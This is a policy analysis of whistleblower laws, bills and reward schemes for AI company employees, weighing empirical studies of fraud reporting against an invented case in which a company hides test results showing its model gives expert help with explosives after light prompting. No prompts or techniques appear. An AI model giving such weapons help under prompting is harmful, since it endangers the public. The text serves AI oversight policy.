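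In other ways, the FRONTIER Act would help a whistleblower more than a ban on retaliation can. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A warning would then reach someone who could act on it, which would raise p. The new office would depend on such warnings because, according to the commentary, it could not issue subpoenas or demand documents.

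The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Retaliation is not among those subjects, so SB 53's ban on it may survive. But the bill would remove some of the state duties whose violations employees can now report, and employees would have to rely on the federal duties instead.

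| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Defence bill amendment | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports of lawful danger | If the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, according to Sayidali and colleagues | Unclear | No protection |
| New safety duties for developers | No | Not in the whistleblower provisions | Yes | Yes |
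| Reward | No | None reported | No | No |
| Latest known stage | In committee, July 2026 | Proposed in June 2026 | Published in June 2026 | In committee, September 2026 |

Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models during tests. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month.

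The omission would be easy to repair. Obernolte has already sponsored two versions of the missing section, and the commentary estimates that restoring it would take a four-line amendment. The 2025 version, without the phrase about an appropriate response, would be the safer one to restore because it names danger directly. Employees would then be protected both when they reported violations of the new duties and when they warned of dangers those duties did not cover.

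## What studies show about protection and rewards

None of these four proposals would pay whistleblowers, although studies of fraud mostly support paying them. The evidence on safety warnings is much thinner and mainly concerns protection.

### Who reports, and what it costs them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

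Of the 17 employees in the study who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet. It may also understate how often employees expose fraud, because it credits a journalist with a scoop even if an insider secretly supplied it.

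Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and recorded 58 facts about each. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases; the figure is a range because the records have gaps. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive and at least a third had a grudge, often alongside other motives. Money was a motive for 27 percent. Only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them, so the 27 percent figure is weak evidence of how people respond when a reward is on offer.

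The larger problem is that all 30 cases are famous and all succeeded. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the cases leave out people whose warnings had no effect and people who never spoke up, so their figures can't show how people who report differ from those who stay silent.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has the best evidence on the long-term financial cost to whistleblowers. It compares up to 1,168 people who filed qui tam suits under the False Claims Act with colleagues of the same sex, similar age and similar position at the same company. Up to ten years later, the whistleblowers' income was 7 to 9 percent lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year.

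| | Whistleblowers studied | Share reporting retaliation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees at large companies | 82% | Very few people |
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | 57–67% | Only famous successes |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who filed qui tam suits | About 79% | Their own accounts, from their lawsuits |

Retaliation was about as common among the qui tam filers as in the smallest sample, but their average loss of income was modest. Dey and colleagues could follow the careers of 89 filers on a networking site. Their average wait for a new job was about a year, and 52 percent of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones.

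But the study used the median income of each person's neighbourhood instead of their salary, so someone who took a large pay cut and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. It also found no sign of social harm, but it relied on records of divorces, legal trouble and traffic violations, which would not show whether friends had cut off contact. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which half reported stress-related health problems.

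Dey and colleagues put the average expected reward at $140,000. A loss of $6,500 a year for ten years, discounted at the 10 percent used in earlier examples, comes to about $40,000, so on average the reward more than covers it. But fewer than 30 percent of the suits ended in a settlement, so most of these whistleblowers probably got nothing. An AI engineer also has far more to lose than the rank-and-file employees who filed most of the suits. A reward of $140,000 would cover about 7 percent of the roughly $2.07 million that the engineer in the earlier example lost.

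### What happens when losing a job costs less

Researchers have studied legal protection much less than rewards. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection in Sarbanes-Oxley led employees to expose more frauds, but their data ended two years after the Act passed. Moberly found that employees rarely won under the Act, which suggests one reason the protection might have had little effect.

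Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied protection indirectly, by examining workplace safety complaints after large increases in unemployment benefits. A dismissed worker loses less income when benefits are higher. Complaints to the regulator rose, and so did violations and penalties, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

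Their main difficulty is that governments don't raise benefits at random, so something else that changed at the same time, such as the local economy, could have affected complaints too. This is less likely because the change in complaints was concentrated in companies where workers had most to fear, but it's still possible, since badly run companies may also have more hazards to complain about.

In the sum set out at the start, higher unemployment benefits lower C, the harm from retaliation, while an antiretaliation statute offers r × R, a chance of compensation later. A prompt payment can be worth more than a much larger award that is uncertain and years away. A worker with a one in five chance of winning $20,000 in six years has a claim worth about $2,300 today, so an extra $4,000 in unemployment benefits would reassure her more. She also wouldn't have to prove why her employer dismissed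 her to receive the benefits.

Unemployment benefits are too small to matter much to an AI engineer with $2 million in shares. A legislature could apply the same principle by making the employer keep paying a dismissed whistleblower while her case continues, as British interim relief does.

### Do higher rewards bring in more good cases?

If money encourages employees to come forward, they should expose more fraud in industries where they can collect a share of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues tested this by comparing health care, where the government pays many of the bills and qui tam suits are common, with other industries. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each company. But health care may differ in other ways, such as its professional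 ethics, and employees exposed only 27 frauds in the whole sample.

Dey and colleagues used a stronger design. Between 1994 and 2007, three federal appeals courts issued rulings that raised the amount whistleblowers could expect to receive from a False Claims Act suit. In 2002, for instance, one court decided that damages could exceed the amount alleged in the original complaint. Each ruling applied only in that court's region, so the researchers could compare courts there with courts elsewhere, using 5,138 suits filed from 1994 to 2012.

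After the rulings, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign of valuable information, though it could also mean the cases were harder. The share of suits the department joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent. These increases are small, but if money had mainly attracted bad cases, both shares should have fallen.

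A whistleblower can often choose where to sue, so some suits might have just moved to the more generous courts. The researchers found no drop in suits in the other courts. About 2,500 suits from the period, roughly a third of the total, were still under seal, so the researchers could not include them.

By contrast, an older study by Nguyen found that higher state-level incentives for qui tam suits did not increase the number of cases or affect their overall quality, but made them last longer. States choose their own incentives, perhaps in response to the fraud they already face, which makes cause and effect harder to separate than with an appeals court ruling. Dey and colleagues' result therefore deserves more weight, but the disagreement is a reason not to expect too much from a small increase in rewards.

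### Do rewards deter fraud?

A whistleblower's suit can recover money, and it may also lead other companies to stop doing what the defendant did. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, estimated this second effect for Medicare. He tracked national spending on the treatments involved in four groups of successful suits, which covered hundreds of defendants. He estimated what Medicare would have spent without the suits by building a comparison from similar kinds of care that the suits did not involve.

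The suits led to $1.9 billion in settlements. Medicare saved an estimated $18.9 billion over five years on the treatments in question, after allowing for extra spending on substitutes. Federal agencies spent less than $108.5 million in 2018 on all whistleblower litigation of this kind.

These were some of the largest successful cases, so a typical suit probably saves much less. Even among the four groups, the ratio of savings to settlements varied widely. Leder-Luis also did not compare the False Claims Act with having no such law. Lower spending is a benefit only if patients did not need the treatment. He checked this for one spinal procedure and found no evidence that the suits had harmed patients.

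A whistleblower gets a share of the settlement, not of the money her report saves later. Someone who exposes a billing scheme in its first month will therefore collect very little, even if she saves Medicare more than a colleague who waits five years.

The SEC programme is harder to study because it began for every US public company at once. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) therefore compared companies that first faced paid whistleblowers under the programme with companies that had already faced them under state law before 2011. Some states had their own false claims acts, under which an accounting fraud could count as fraud on the state if the state's pension fund owned shares in the company.

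Fraud became 12 to 22 percent less likely at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Berger and Lee cite an estimate that about 11.2 percent of large public companies are committing fraud at any given time. A 17 percent reduction, the middle of their range, would mean about 19 fewer companies committing fraud in every thousand.

Wiedman and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). They studied abnormal accruals, which are unusual patterns in accounting entries such as sales a company has booked but not yet been paid for. In data from 2006 to 2014, abnormal accruals at US companies fell by about 11 percent after the programme began, a larger drop than in Canada. They did not fall significantly at health care companies, which had long faced qui tam suits.

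Both studies infer manipulation from companies' accounts rather than counting proven frauds, and the years they cover include the financial crisis. Dodd-Frank introduced its ban on retaliation together with the rewards, so both may have contributed to the fall in suspicious accounting. Berger and Lee have some evidence that money mattered, since state false claims acts deterred more fraud where they offered whistleblowers stronger financial incentives. They did not assess what the programme costs companies or the government.

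### Givati's model of the best reward

A reward has to be large enough to bring out true reports without making false ones too attractive. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models this trade-off with an employer who may break the law and an employee who may report a real violation or invent one. The employee loses something by reporting. The reward deters violations because it leads the employer to expect a report.

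Suppose a company could save $8 million by skipping a legally required test, and the fine is $20 million. It will run the test only if it expects at least a 40 percent chance of a fine. One employee would know about the violation, and a true report from her would lead to a fine 80 percent of the time. The company will therefore run the test only if it believes she is at least 50 percent likely to report.

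The potential whistleblower in this example cares only about money. Reporting would cost her between nothing and $2 million, with every amount equally likely, and only she knows the figure. For her to report half the time, the expected reward must be $1 million. She has a four-in-five chance of collecting, so the government must offer $1.25 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Reward needed | Share of the fine |
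|---|---|---|
| As described, and false reports always fail | $1.25 million | 6% |
| Reporting costs her up to $4 million | $2.5 million | 13% |
| True reports succeed only half the time | $3.2 million | 16% |
| The fine is only $10 million | $2.5 million | 25% |
| False reports succeed 40 percent of the time | $1.67 million | 8% |
| False reports succeed 60 percent of the time | No reward works | – |

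A smaller fine calls for a larger reward because the company loses less from each report, so it will be deterred only if it expects reports more often. Awards set as a percentage of the fine shrink instead. If the fine is halved, so is the award, even though the employee needs twice as much.

In the last row, the reward is $2.5 million, and a company would gain by breaking the law. The employee would report every real violation, costing a guilty company $16 million on average. But she would also invent a violation at an honest company three times out of four, costing it $9 million on average. Breaking the law would therefore add only $7 million to the company's expected fines and save it $8 million. A larger reward would only produce more false reports, since she would already be reporting every real violation.

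Givati concludes that the best reward rises with the risk of false reports up to a point, then drops to zero. It also rises with the harm the whistleblower suffers from reporting, then drops to zero once that harm outweighs the benefit of enforcing the law. Beri and Baker use the rising part of this pattern to argue that AI insiders, who have a lot to lose, should receive especially large rewards, but they don't mention the drop. The drop probably doesn't matter for a violation that could kill thousands of people, since preventing that is worth far more than any engineer's career, but it might matter for a minor breach of a reporting rule.

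### Does money displace moral motives?

The employee in Givati's model does not act on conscience, whereas most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases seem to have done so. A payment could lead to fewer reports if it makes reporting feel like betraying a colleague for money.

Feldman and Lobel's *The incentives matrix*, the survey experiment with more than 2,000 employees, compared four legal approaches: protection from retaliation, a duty to report, fines for failing to report, and money. Givati's *Optimal IRS and SEC Whistleblower Rewards* (2018) reports that Feldman and Lobel concluded money may be unnecessary or even counterproductive when most people find the violation morally offensive. A legal duty to report may then be enough. This implies that money is most useful for violations that cause little outrage, such as a technical breach of an accounting rule.

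A small reward may produce fewer reports than no reward. Suppose an engineer values fixing a problem at $300,000, but any offer of money makes her feel like an informer and cuts that value to $100,000. With a $50,000 reward, a successful report would be worth $150,000 to her, half its value without the offer. Only a reward above $200,000 would make her more willing to report, and at $2 million the loss of moral motive would hardly matter. If people react this way, a legislature should offer either a substantial reward or none.

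Survey answers are weak evidence about what people do when their own jobs are at stake. Laboratory experiments involve small amounts of real money. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in one such experiment that rewards significantly increased whistleblowing and did not substantially crowd out the wish for other people's approval. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) found that rewards, fines for staying silent and even a simple instruction to report all made people more likely to report.

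*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021) describes a field experiment with 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry. The experiment found that a financial incentive could make people less likely to report a colleague when they thought it wrong to earn money by harming one.

Reporting the company is more like reporting a colleague at an AI start-up than it is elsewhere, because if the report lowers the company's value, the whistleblower's colleagues lose part of their savings. They may resent it more if she was paid. A programme could reduce this problem by keeping her award secret, as the SEC does.

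The evidence doesn't justify rejecting large rewards for reporting fraud. When the courts made qui tam suits more lucrative, people filed more of them. But protection and a clear duty to report may achieve more per dollar than large rewards when a danger already horrifies the staff who know about it.

### Do bounties draw false tips?

The British regulators' 2014 note warned that rewards might attract malicious or speculative tips. Rewards do attract useless ones, as the SEC's two mass filers show. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. This is true for deterrence, as the example above shows, but staff still have to read every tip, and an understaffed agency may miss a good one.

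Dey and colleagues found that higher rewards did not lower the quality of qui tam suits. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in health care than in other industries, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of rewards because they counted lawsuits by shareholders, not reports by whistleblowers.

It may not apply to bounties, however. A whistleblower who files a qui tam lawsuit needs a lawyer, who has reason to turn away weak claims, but anyone can send a tip to an agency. Casey and Niblett, whose model Givati summarises, conclude that when officials can't easily verify a claim, lawsuits screen out inaccurate information better than agency programmes do.

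Protection can attract false reports too, since a poor performer who expects to lose her job has a reason to make a report if it will protect her. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment in which protecting people based on their beliefs produced more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Requiring facts for protection reduced the problem. Legislators who reject bounties because of false tips therefore have reason to worry about loosely worded protection as well.

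Buccirossi and colleagues note that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several US reward programmes. They recommend setting rewards, penalties for lying and the standard of proof together. A legislature that doubles the reward should also make sure investigators are good at telling true reports from false ones.

### Do bounties weaken internal reporting?

A company that is told about a problem can fix it faster than an agency can. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), a reward for reports to the regulator initially encourages employees to report internally. The company risks more by ignoring a warning if the employee could then collect the reward, so it is more likely to act on the warning.

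Beyond a certain level, a reward can discourage an employee from warning her company against committing a crime. As Iwasaki explained in *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018), an employee who persuades her company not to commit a crime loses the chance of being paid for reporting it. If preventing the crime is worth $300,000 to her, she will warn the company when the reward she gives up is worth $100,000, but perhaps not when it is worth $1 million.

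Actual rewards don't seem to have reached that level. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of qui tam filers who had first complained inside the company. The study could not include complaints that companies resolved without a lawsuit, so it may have missed a decline among those. The filers said most companies had ignored their complaints and only 6 percent had opened an internal investigation, though companies that listen are less likely to end up in such a sample.

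The SEC's rewards may have improved internal systems. Wiedman and Zhu found that companies reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls, including their ethics hotlines, after the programme began. They also describe an earlier study of the companies that had lobbied against the programme, arguing that it would undermine internal reporting. Those companies had significantly weaker internal systems than companies that did not lobby.

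Very large rewards could still do harm by changing how employers behave. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* (McCombs School of Business) describes a model in which managers who find a safety flaw stop telling employees about it, because employees might report the flaw instead of fixing it. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) models an employer who avoids hiring a productive worker for fear that she will report a violation.

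These are only predictions, but the first is a serious concern for AI. A developer that restricted test results to a few loyal executives would have fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer people able to make the model safe. Legislators could discourage this by requiring developers to share safety test results with their safety staff.

### Warnings about harm that has not happened

Most of this research measures success in money. This works for fraud because a court can calculate what the government or investors lost. But if an engineer's warning prevents a disaster, there is no loss to calculate, and nobody can be certain the disaster would have happened.

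It is also difficult to decide which warnings were false. Suppose 100 engineers each correctly warn of a separate danger that has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident. If nobody acts, about five accidents will follow, and the other warnings will look mistaken even though they were sound. If an agency paid only after an accident, it would reward about five people, whose warnings had failed to prevent the accidents. If it paid all 100, it would struggle to refuse someone who had invented a danger.

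In Givati's model, rewards fail when investigators can't tell true reports from false ones. His survey of the research describes a related argument by Engstrom about why American bounties have rarely spread beyond fraud. Engstrom argued that it depends on how direct the harm is and how definite the legal rule is. Overbilling Medicare does direct harm and breaks a definite rule, but neither is true of an AI model that might help a terrorist in two years' time.

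The evidence on fraud is therefore most relevant to safety violations that an investigator can verify now. If an AI developer hides a test result that it must report, there will be documents, a specific rule and perhaps a fine, much as there are when a hospital submits a false bill. An agency can pay for proof of concealment without deciding how likely a disaster was. Even then, a new AI regulator may deter companies less than the SEC does until it has shown that it will impose large fines.

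Timing also limits the comparison. Qui tam suits stay under seal for about two years on average, and litigation then takes more than a year. That is fast enough to recover stolen money but far too slow to stop the release of a dangerous AI model.

The unemployment benefits study is the closest match for warnings about lawful dangers. It concerns physical hazards, and workers spoke up more when dismissal became less costly, even though they received no reward. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* finds that deterring worker complaints makes workplaces less safe, which is relevant to the many AI employees on visas.

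Workers often fail to report even the hazards in these studies, which a trained inspector can visit and compare with existing standards. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, attribute this partly to employees not knowing that a whistleblower programme exists or doubting that the regulator will investigate. Employees of AI companies have more reason for doubt, because it is often unclear which agency, if any, could act on their warnings.

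## One warning from an AI company under each design

The laws and bills described so far would treat the same warning very differently. The following case, which is invented, shows how.

A safety researcher works in San Francisco for a private AI company with $5 billion in annual revenue, which makes it a large frontier developer under California's SB 53. She owns $2 million of vested shares that she can sell only when the company arranges a sale. Ten days before the company releases a new model, her team finds that, with a little prompting, the model gives expert help building conventional explosives and using them in attacks. Her manager reads the results, leaves them out of the public safety report and goes ahead with the release.

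This section adapts its example of a danger from one that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, used to show how much an early version of SB 53 left out.

The researcher thinks there is an even chance that the company would retaliate if she went to the government. Retaliation could cost her the whole $2 million, so her expected loss is $1 million. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that an official would act on her report. This example leaves out her salary to keep the sums simple.

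### Which laws would protect her

The table applies the five questions about whistleblower laws to her warning. Where a law would protect her only under different facts, the last three columns show what she would get under those facts.

| Law | Does it cover her warning? | Safe recipient | Remedy and delay | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if the company were listed and had misled investors | Her manager, a federal agency or Congress | Her job and back pay. She can go to court after 180 days | None |
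| False Claims Act | Only if the company had lied to get public money | The Justice Department, through a sealed lawsuit | Double back pay, straight from a court | 15–30% of the proceeds, often after several years |
| SEC programme | Only if the company had misled investors | The SEC, before the company punishes her | Double back pay, straight from a court | 10–30% if sanctions exceed $1 million, often after several years |
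| California, section 1102.5 | Only if the company had broken a law or rule | Her manager or a government agency | Damages and up to $10,000, from a court or a private arbitrator | None |
| SB 53 | Only if the results showed a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Her manager, the attorney general or a federal authority | A court can restore her job while the case continues | None |
| New York, section 740, if she worked in Manhattan | Yes | A supervisor first, then a public body | Lost pay and up to $10,000, from a court | None |
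| British law, if she worked in London | Yes, if the danger is "likely" | Her employer or a listed regulator; the press in some cases | Unlimited compensation. Her pay may continue if she applies within seven days | None |
| EU Directive, if she worked in Paris | Only if the company had broken EU law | Her employer or an authority; the press in some cases | Depends on French law | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Probably, because her manager knew and did nothing | A supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress | Double back pay. She could go to court after 180 days | None |

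No current law clearly protects this warning in San Francisco, where she works. New York and British law would probably protect it, and so would the federal bill, but none would pay her. The two programmes that pay would be open to her only if the company had lied to investors or the government.

She can at least get advice before she decides. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders question independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. It also helps them find lawyers, some of whom work for free.

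### If the tests had found a different danger

Suppose the model had given expert help with making a pathogen. SB 53 counts such help as a way a model could cause a catastrophe, and requires a large frontier developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, by the time it releases a model. The researcher could therefore report a violation, and both SB 53 and section 1102.5 would protect her.

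The company might reply that it left out the results for safety reasons. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows a developer to remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But the developer must normally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This defence would be hard to use if the published report gave no hint of the pathogen tests, and the attorney general could ask for the full version.

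In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility under SB 53. This researcher remains eligible because assessing such risks is her job. A product designer who saw the same file could rely on section 1102.5 to report the hidden pathogen results, but not to report the explosives.

Her protection in California therefore depends on the type of weapon, even though a bomb may kill more people than a failed attempt to make a pathogen. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI had urged the governor's experts to recommend the wording on danger that other whistleblower laws use. It also asked them not to make a breach of company policy a condition of protection. With the other laws' wording on danger, SB 53 would have covered both versions of her warning.

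A legislature can also help her by writing more rules for developers. In November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations for state safety standards that every AI company would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state could also order a shutdown in an emergency. If one of the standards required companies to disclose when their models give serious help with weapons, hiding the explosives results would violate it.

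These are only recommendations so far. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work on them with the legislature from January, and that Representative Trahan has released a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor for AI rules. A floor would normally let California keep stricter rules.

More rules would also give employees more to keep track of. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a reference guide to the existing Californian and European duties, written for staff at AI companies.

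### What a share of the fine would be worth

California pays no bounties under SB 53. If it adopted the SEC's percentages, the researcher would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine. Fines under SB 53 depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. For one violation fined at the maximum, her award would be $100,000 to $300,000, or 5 to 15 percent of what her shares are worth.

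The EU's maximum fine is much higher. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of $5 billion, the maximum is $150 million.

The table compares these ceilings with two earlier Californian proposals. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The vetoed SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of computing and capped them at 10 percent of that cost for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The example assumes that computing cost $200 million.

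| Basis for the fine | Largest fine | Award of 10–30% | Value to her at a one in ten chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 | $10,000–$30,000 |
| SB 53 before the cut, one violation | $10 million | $1–3 million | $100,000–$300,000 |
| SB 1047, first violation | $20 million | $2–6 million | $200,000–$600,000 |
| EU AI Act | $150 million | $15–45 million | $1.5–4.5 million |

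Her expected loss is $1 million, so only the European fine could fund an award large enough to cover it. With a one in ten chance of being paid, she would need an award of $10 million, which would require a fine of between $33 million and $100 million. If the money took five years to arrive and she could borrow only at 10 percent, she would need an award of about $16 million.

The EU figures are maximums, and the Commission may impose much smaller fines. It also offers whistleblowers no rewards. But European lawmakers could fund substantial rewards from a share of the fines they have already authorised. Even a small developer could owe €15 million, which would support an award of €1.5 million to €4.5 million.

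An employee would still need an infringement to report. Article 101 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*) also allows fines for answering a formal request from the Commission with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the Commission had formally requested the company's test results and the company had left out the explosives tests, the researcher could report the omission.

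In California, the award might be larger if the company had broken SB 53 several times. Leaving out the pathogen results could be one violation, and falsely claiming to have followed its own safety framework another. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. For the researcher to receive at least $2 million, the company would have to pay seven maximum fines if the researcher's share were 30 percent, or 20 if it were 10 percent.

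If California copied the SEC's rules exactly, nobody could earn an award from a single SB 53 violation, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million and SB 53 caps each fine at $1 million. California would have to lower the threshold. A whistleblower couldn't bring a qui tam suit instead, because only the attorney general can sue for the fine. SB 53 also sets fines only for large frontier developers, so a violation by a smaller one would produce no money to share.

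Reporting could also reduce the value of her shares. If the news cut the company's value by 10 percent, she would lose $200,000, which is as much as an award of 20 percent of the maximum SB 53 fine.

All these sums apply only if the company broke a rule. If it hid only the explosives results, there would be no fine in California, so a reward of 30 percent of the fine would be zero.

### Paying from a fixed fund

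A legislature could avoid this problem by setting money aside in advance. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year into a public fund, the fund could pay $2 million each for 25 useful warnings a year, whether or not anyone had broken a law. Britain's rewards for cartel informants, which have a fixed maximum, are a partial precedent.

An award of $2 million equals the value of the researcher's shares, but a one in ten chance of receiving it is worth only $200,000 to her. The fund would have to offer $10 million to make up for her expected loss, and it could then afford only five awards a year. Awards from a fixed fund are therefore an expensive way to replace protection against retaliation.

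Officials could not prove that an explosion would have happened, so the fund should pay for facts they can check now: that the tests took place, that the company hid the results, and that the results would have mattered to a regulator.

If the fund paid for alarming results, safety researchers would have a reason to keep coaxing a model until it produced one. They might also delay telling a manager who would have fixed the problem. Paying only for evidence of concealment reduces both risks. But the fund should not copy the rules that exclude compliance staff from some reward programmes, because they could also exclude safety researchers, who do similar work and often have the evidence.

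The money might go further if the fund reduced insiders' losses. It could pay legal bills, as AIWI's defence grants do, or lend to whistleblowers against shares they cannot sell. If the researcher borrowed $1 million and repaid it after the next share sale, the fund would spend very little. The fund would lose money if the company failed or cancelled her shares, but the loan would still have covered her living costs in the meantime.

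Gitau and colleagues suggest another source of money. If an employer retaliated, a court could make it hand over the employee's unvested shares. They compare this incentive to the SEC's bounties, but it would not require a fine for the underlying conduct, so it could work for warnings about lawful dangers if a statute protected those warnings. It would pay only people whom the company punished, and it would add nothing for this researcher, whose shares have already vested.

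Ganz and Koch would ideally send civil penalties for retaliation to the victim instead of the state. They want those penalties to be a proportion of revenue, and Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum of 1 percent. If Congress adopted both ideas, the researcher could receive up to $50 million for being fired, more than the largest award in the bounty table. That would deter retaliation, but it would also give employees a strong reason to get themselves fired. A legislature could avoid creating that incentive by paying the victim for her losses and sending the rest to a fund for other whistleblowers.

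### An office that can judge technical reports

The researcher also needs to find an official who understands her evidence. Beri and Baker propose a central office for the whole AI industry that would receive and investigate reports, and protect and pay whistleblowers. It would accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform. It would also advise people who were distressed or unsure whether they had reason to suspect a violation. Employees could learn about the office through mandatory training at AI companies.

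Technical staff would save the office a lot of work. Suppose it receives 200 reports a year, and ten of them describe a serious danger that a company is hiding. Reviewers with AI expertise recognise nine of the ten and wrongly pass on 10 percent of the other 190, so investigators receive 28 cases. Reviewers without that expertise recognise only six and wrongly pass on 40 percent of the other 190, so investigators receive 82.

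Ganz and Koch would also accept an agency that has ready access to outside experts. That may be more realistic, since few public agencies can match the pay at AI companies. The experts would have to be independent of the company under suspicion, which could exclude many of the people who know its models best.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests giving the job to an agency that already handles confidential information from developers. In California, that is the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need them. But SB 53 directs employees to the attorney general or an unspecified "federal authority". Luskin finds it unclear whether the law means California's attorney general or the federal one.

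Even if the researcher convinced an expert office that the model was dangerous, the office might have no authority to delay the release. Ganz and Koch think an agency with the power to act is as important as the protections for whistleblowers. California's proposed shutdown power would help in an emergency. For less urgent dangers, an office could ask the company to explain its safeguards or order an independent test.

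### Which changes would persuade her to report

We can compare these proposals using the calculation from the first section. With no protection or reward, the researcher will report only if she values fixing the problem at more than $10 million, because she has a one in ten chance of success and an expected loss of $1 million. The table shows how much each change would lower that figure.

| Change | How much she must value fixing the problem |
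|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| $1 million reward | $9 million |
| Legal protection: an even chance of a remedy worth $1.6 million to her today | $6 million |
| Anonymous reporting that halves the chance of retaliation | $5 million |
| Expert office that triples the chance of action to 30 percent | $3.3 million |
| Protection, anonymity and the office together | $1 million |
| The same three and a $1 million reward | Nothing |
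| $10 million reward alone | Nothing |

A 50 percent chance of a remedy is optimistic. If her chance were 20 percent, as the Sarbanes-Oxley record suggests, protection alone would lower the figure only to $8.4 million.

A reward of $1 million does little by itself because she will probably never receive it. With the other three changes, the same reward is enough to change her decision. A very large reward could change it without them, but only if the company owed a very large fine or a fund could afford to pay her.

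These numbers are invented, and someone who sees a 50 percent chance of action would react differently. But the result explains why the main proposals for AI insiders put so little emphasis on money. The Institute for Law & AI sees whistleblower law as a cheap way for the government to gather information. Its three main questions for legislators concern the reporting process, the scope of protection and contracts that silence employees, not rewards. Ganz and Koch's list of best practices also omits bounties, although Beri and Baker recommend them for violations of AI regulations.

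For dangers that break no law, protection for whistleblowers and an office that can act on their reports should come first. In a post, the think tank LawAI takes a similar view of the federal bill, calling coverage of dangers to public safety the most important thing the bill does. Bounties could follow when there are safety rules with large fines, and they would be most useful for exposing companies that hide test results.

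### Trade secrets and model weights

The strongest objection to broad protection is that it could excuse theft. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of its engineers. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Criminals or foreign governments could also learn from a public disclosure how to reproduce a dangerous capability.

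LawAI proposes protecting only reports to a designated office that can handle them securely. A summary of the tests, a few of the model's answers and the names of the people who saw them would be enough to start an investigation, so the researcher would not need to send the model itself. The office could then ask the company for the rest.

Even that file would be sensitive, because the prompts that made the model explain how to build a bomb would be useful to a terrorist. An office that collected such prompts from several developers would attract spies, so it would need better security than an ordinary complaints hotline. It could reduce the risk by inspecting the most dangerous material at the company instead of keeping copies.

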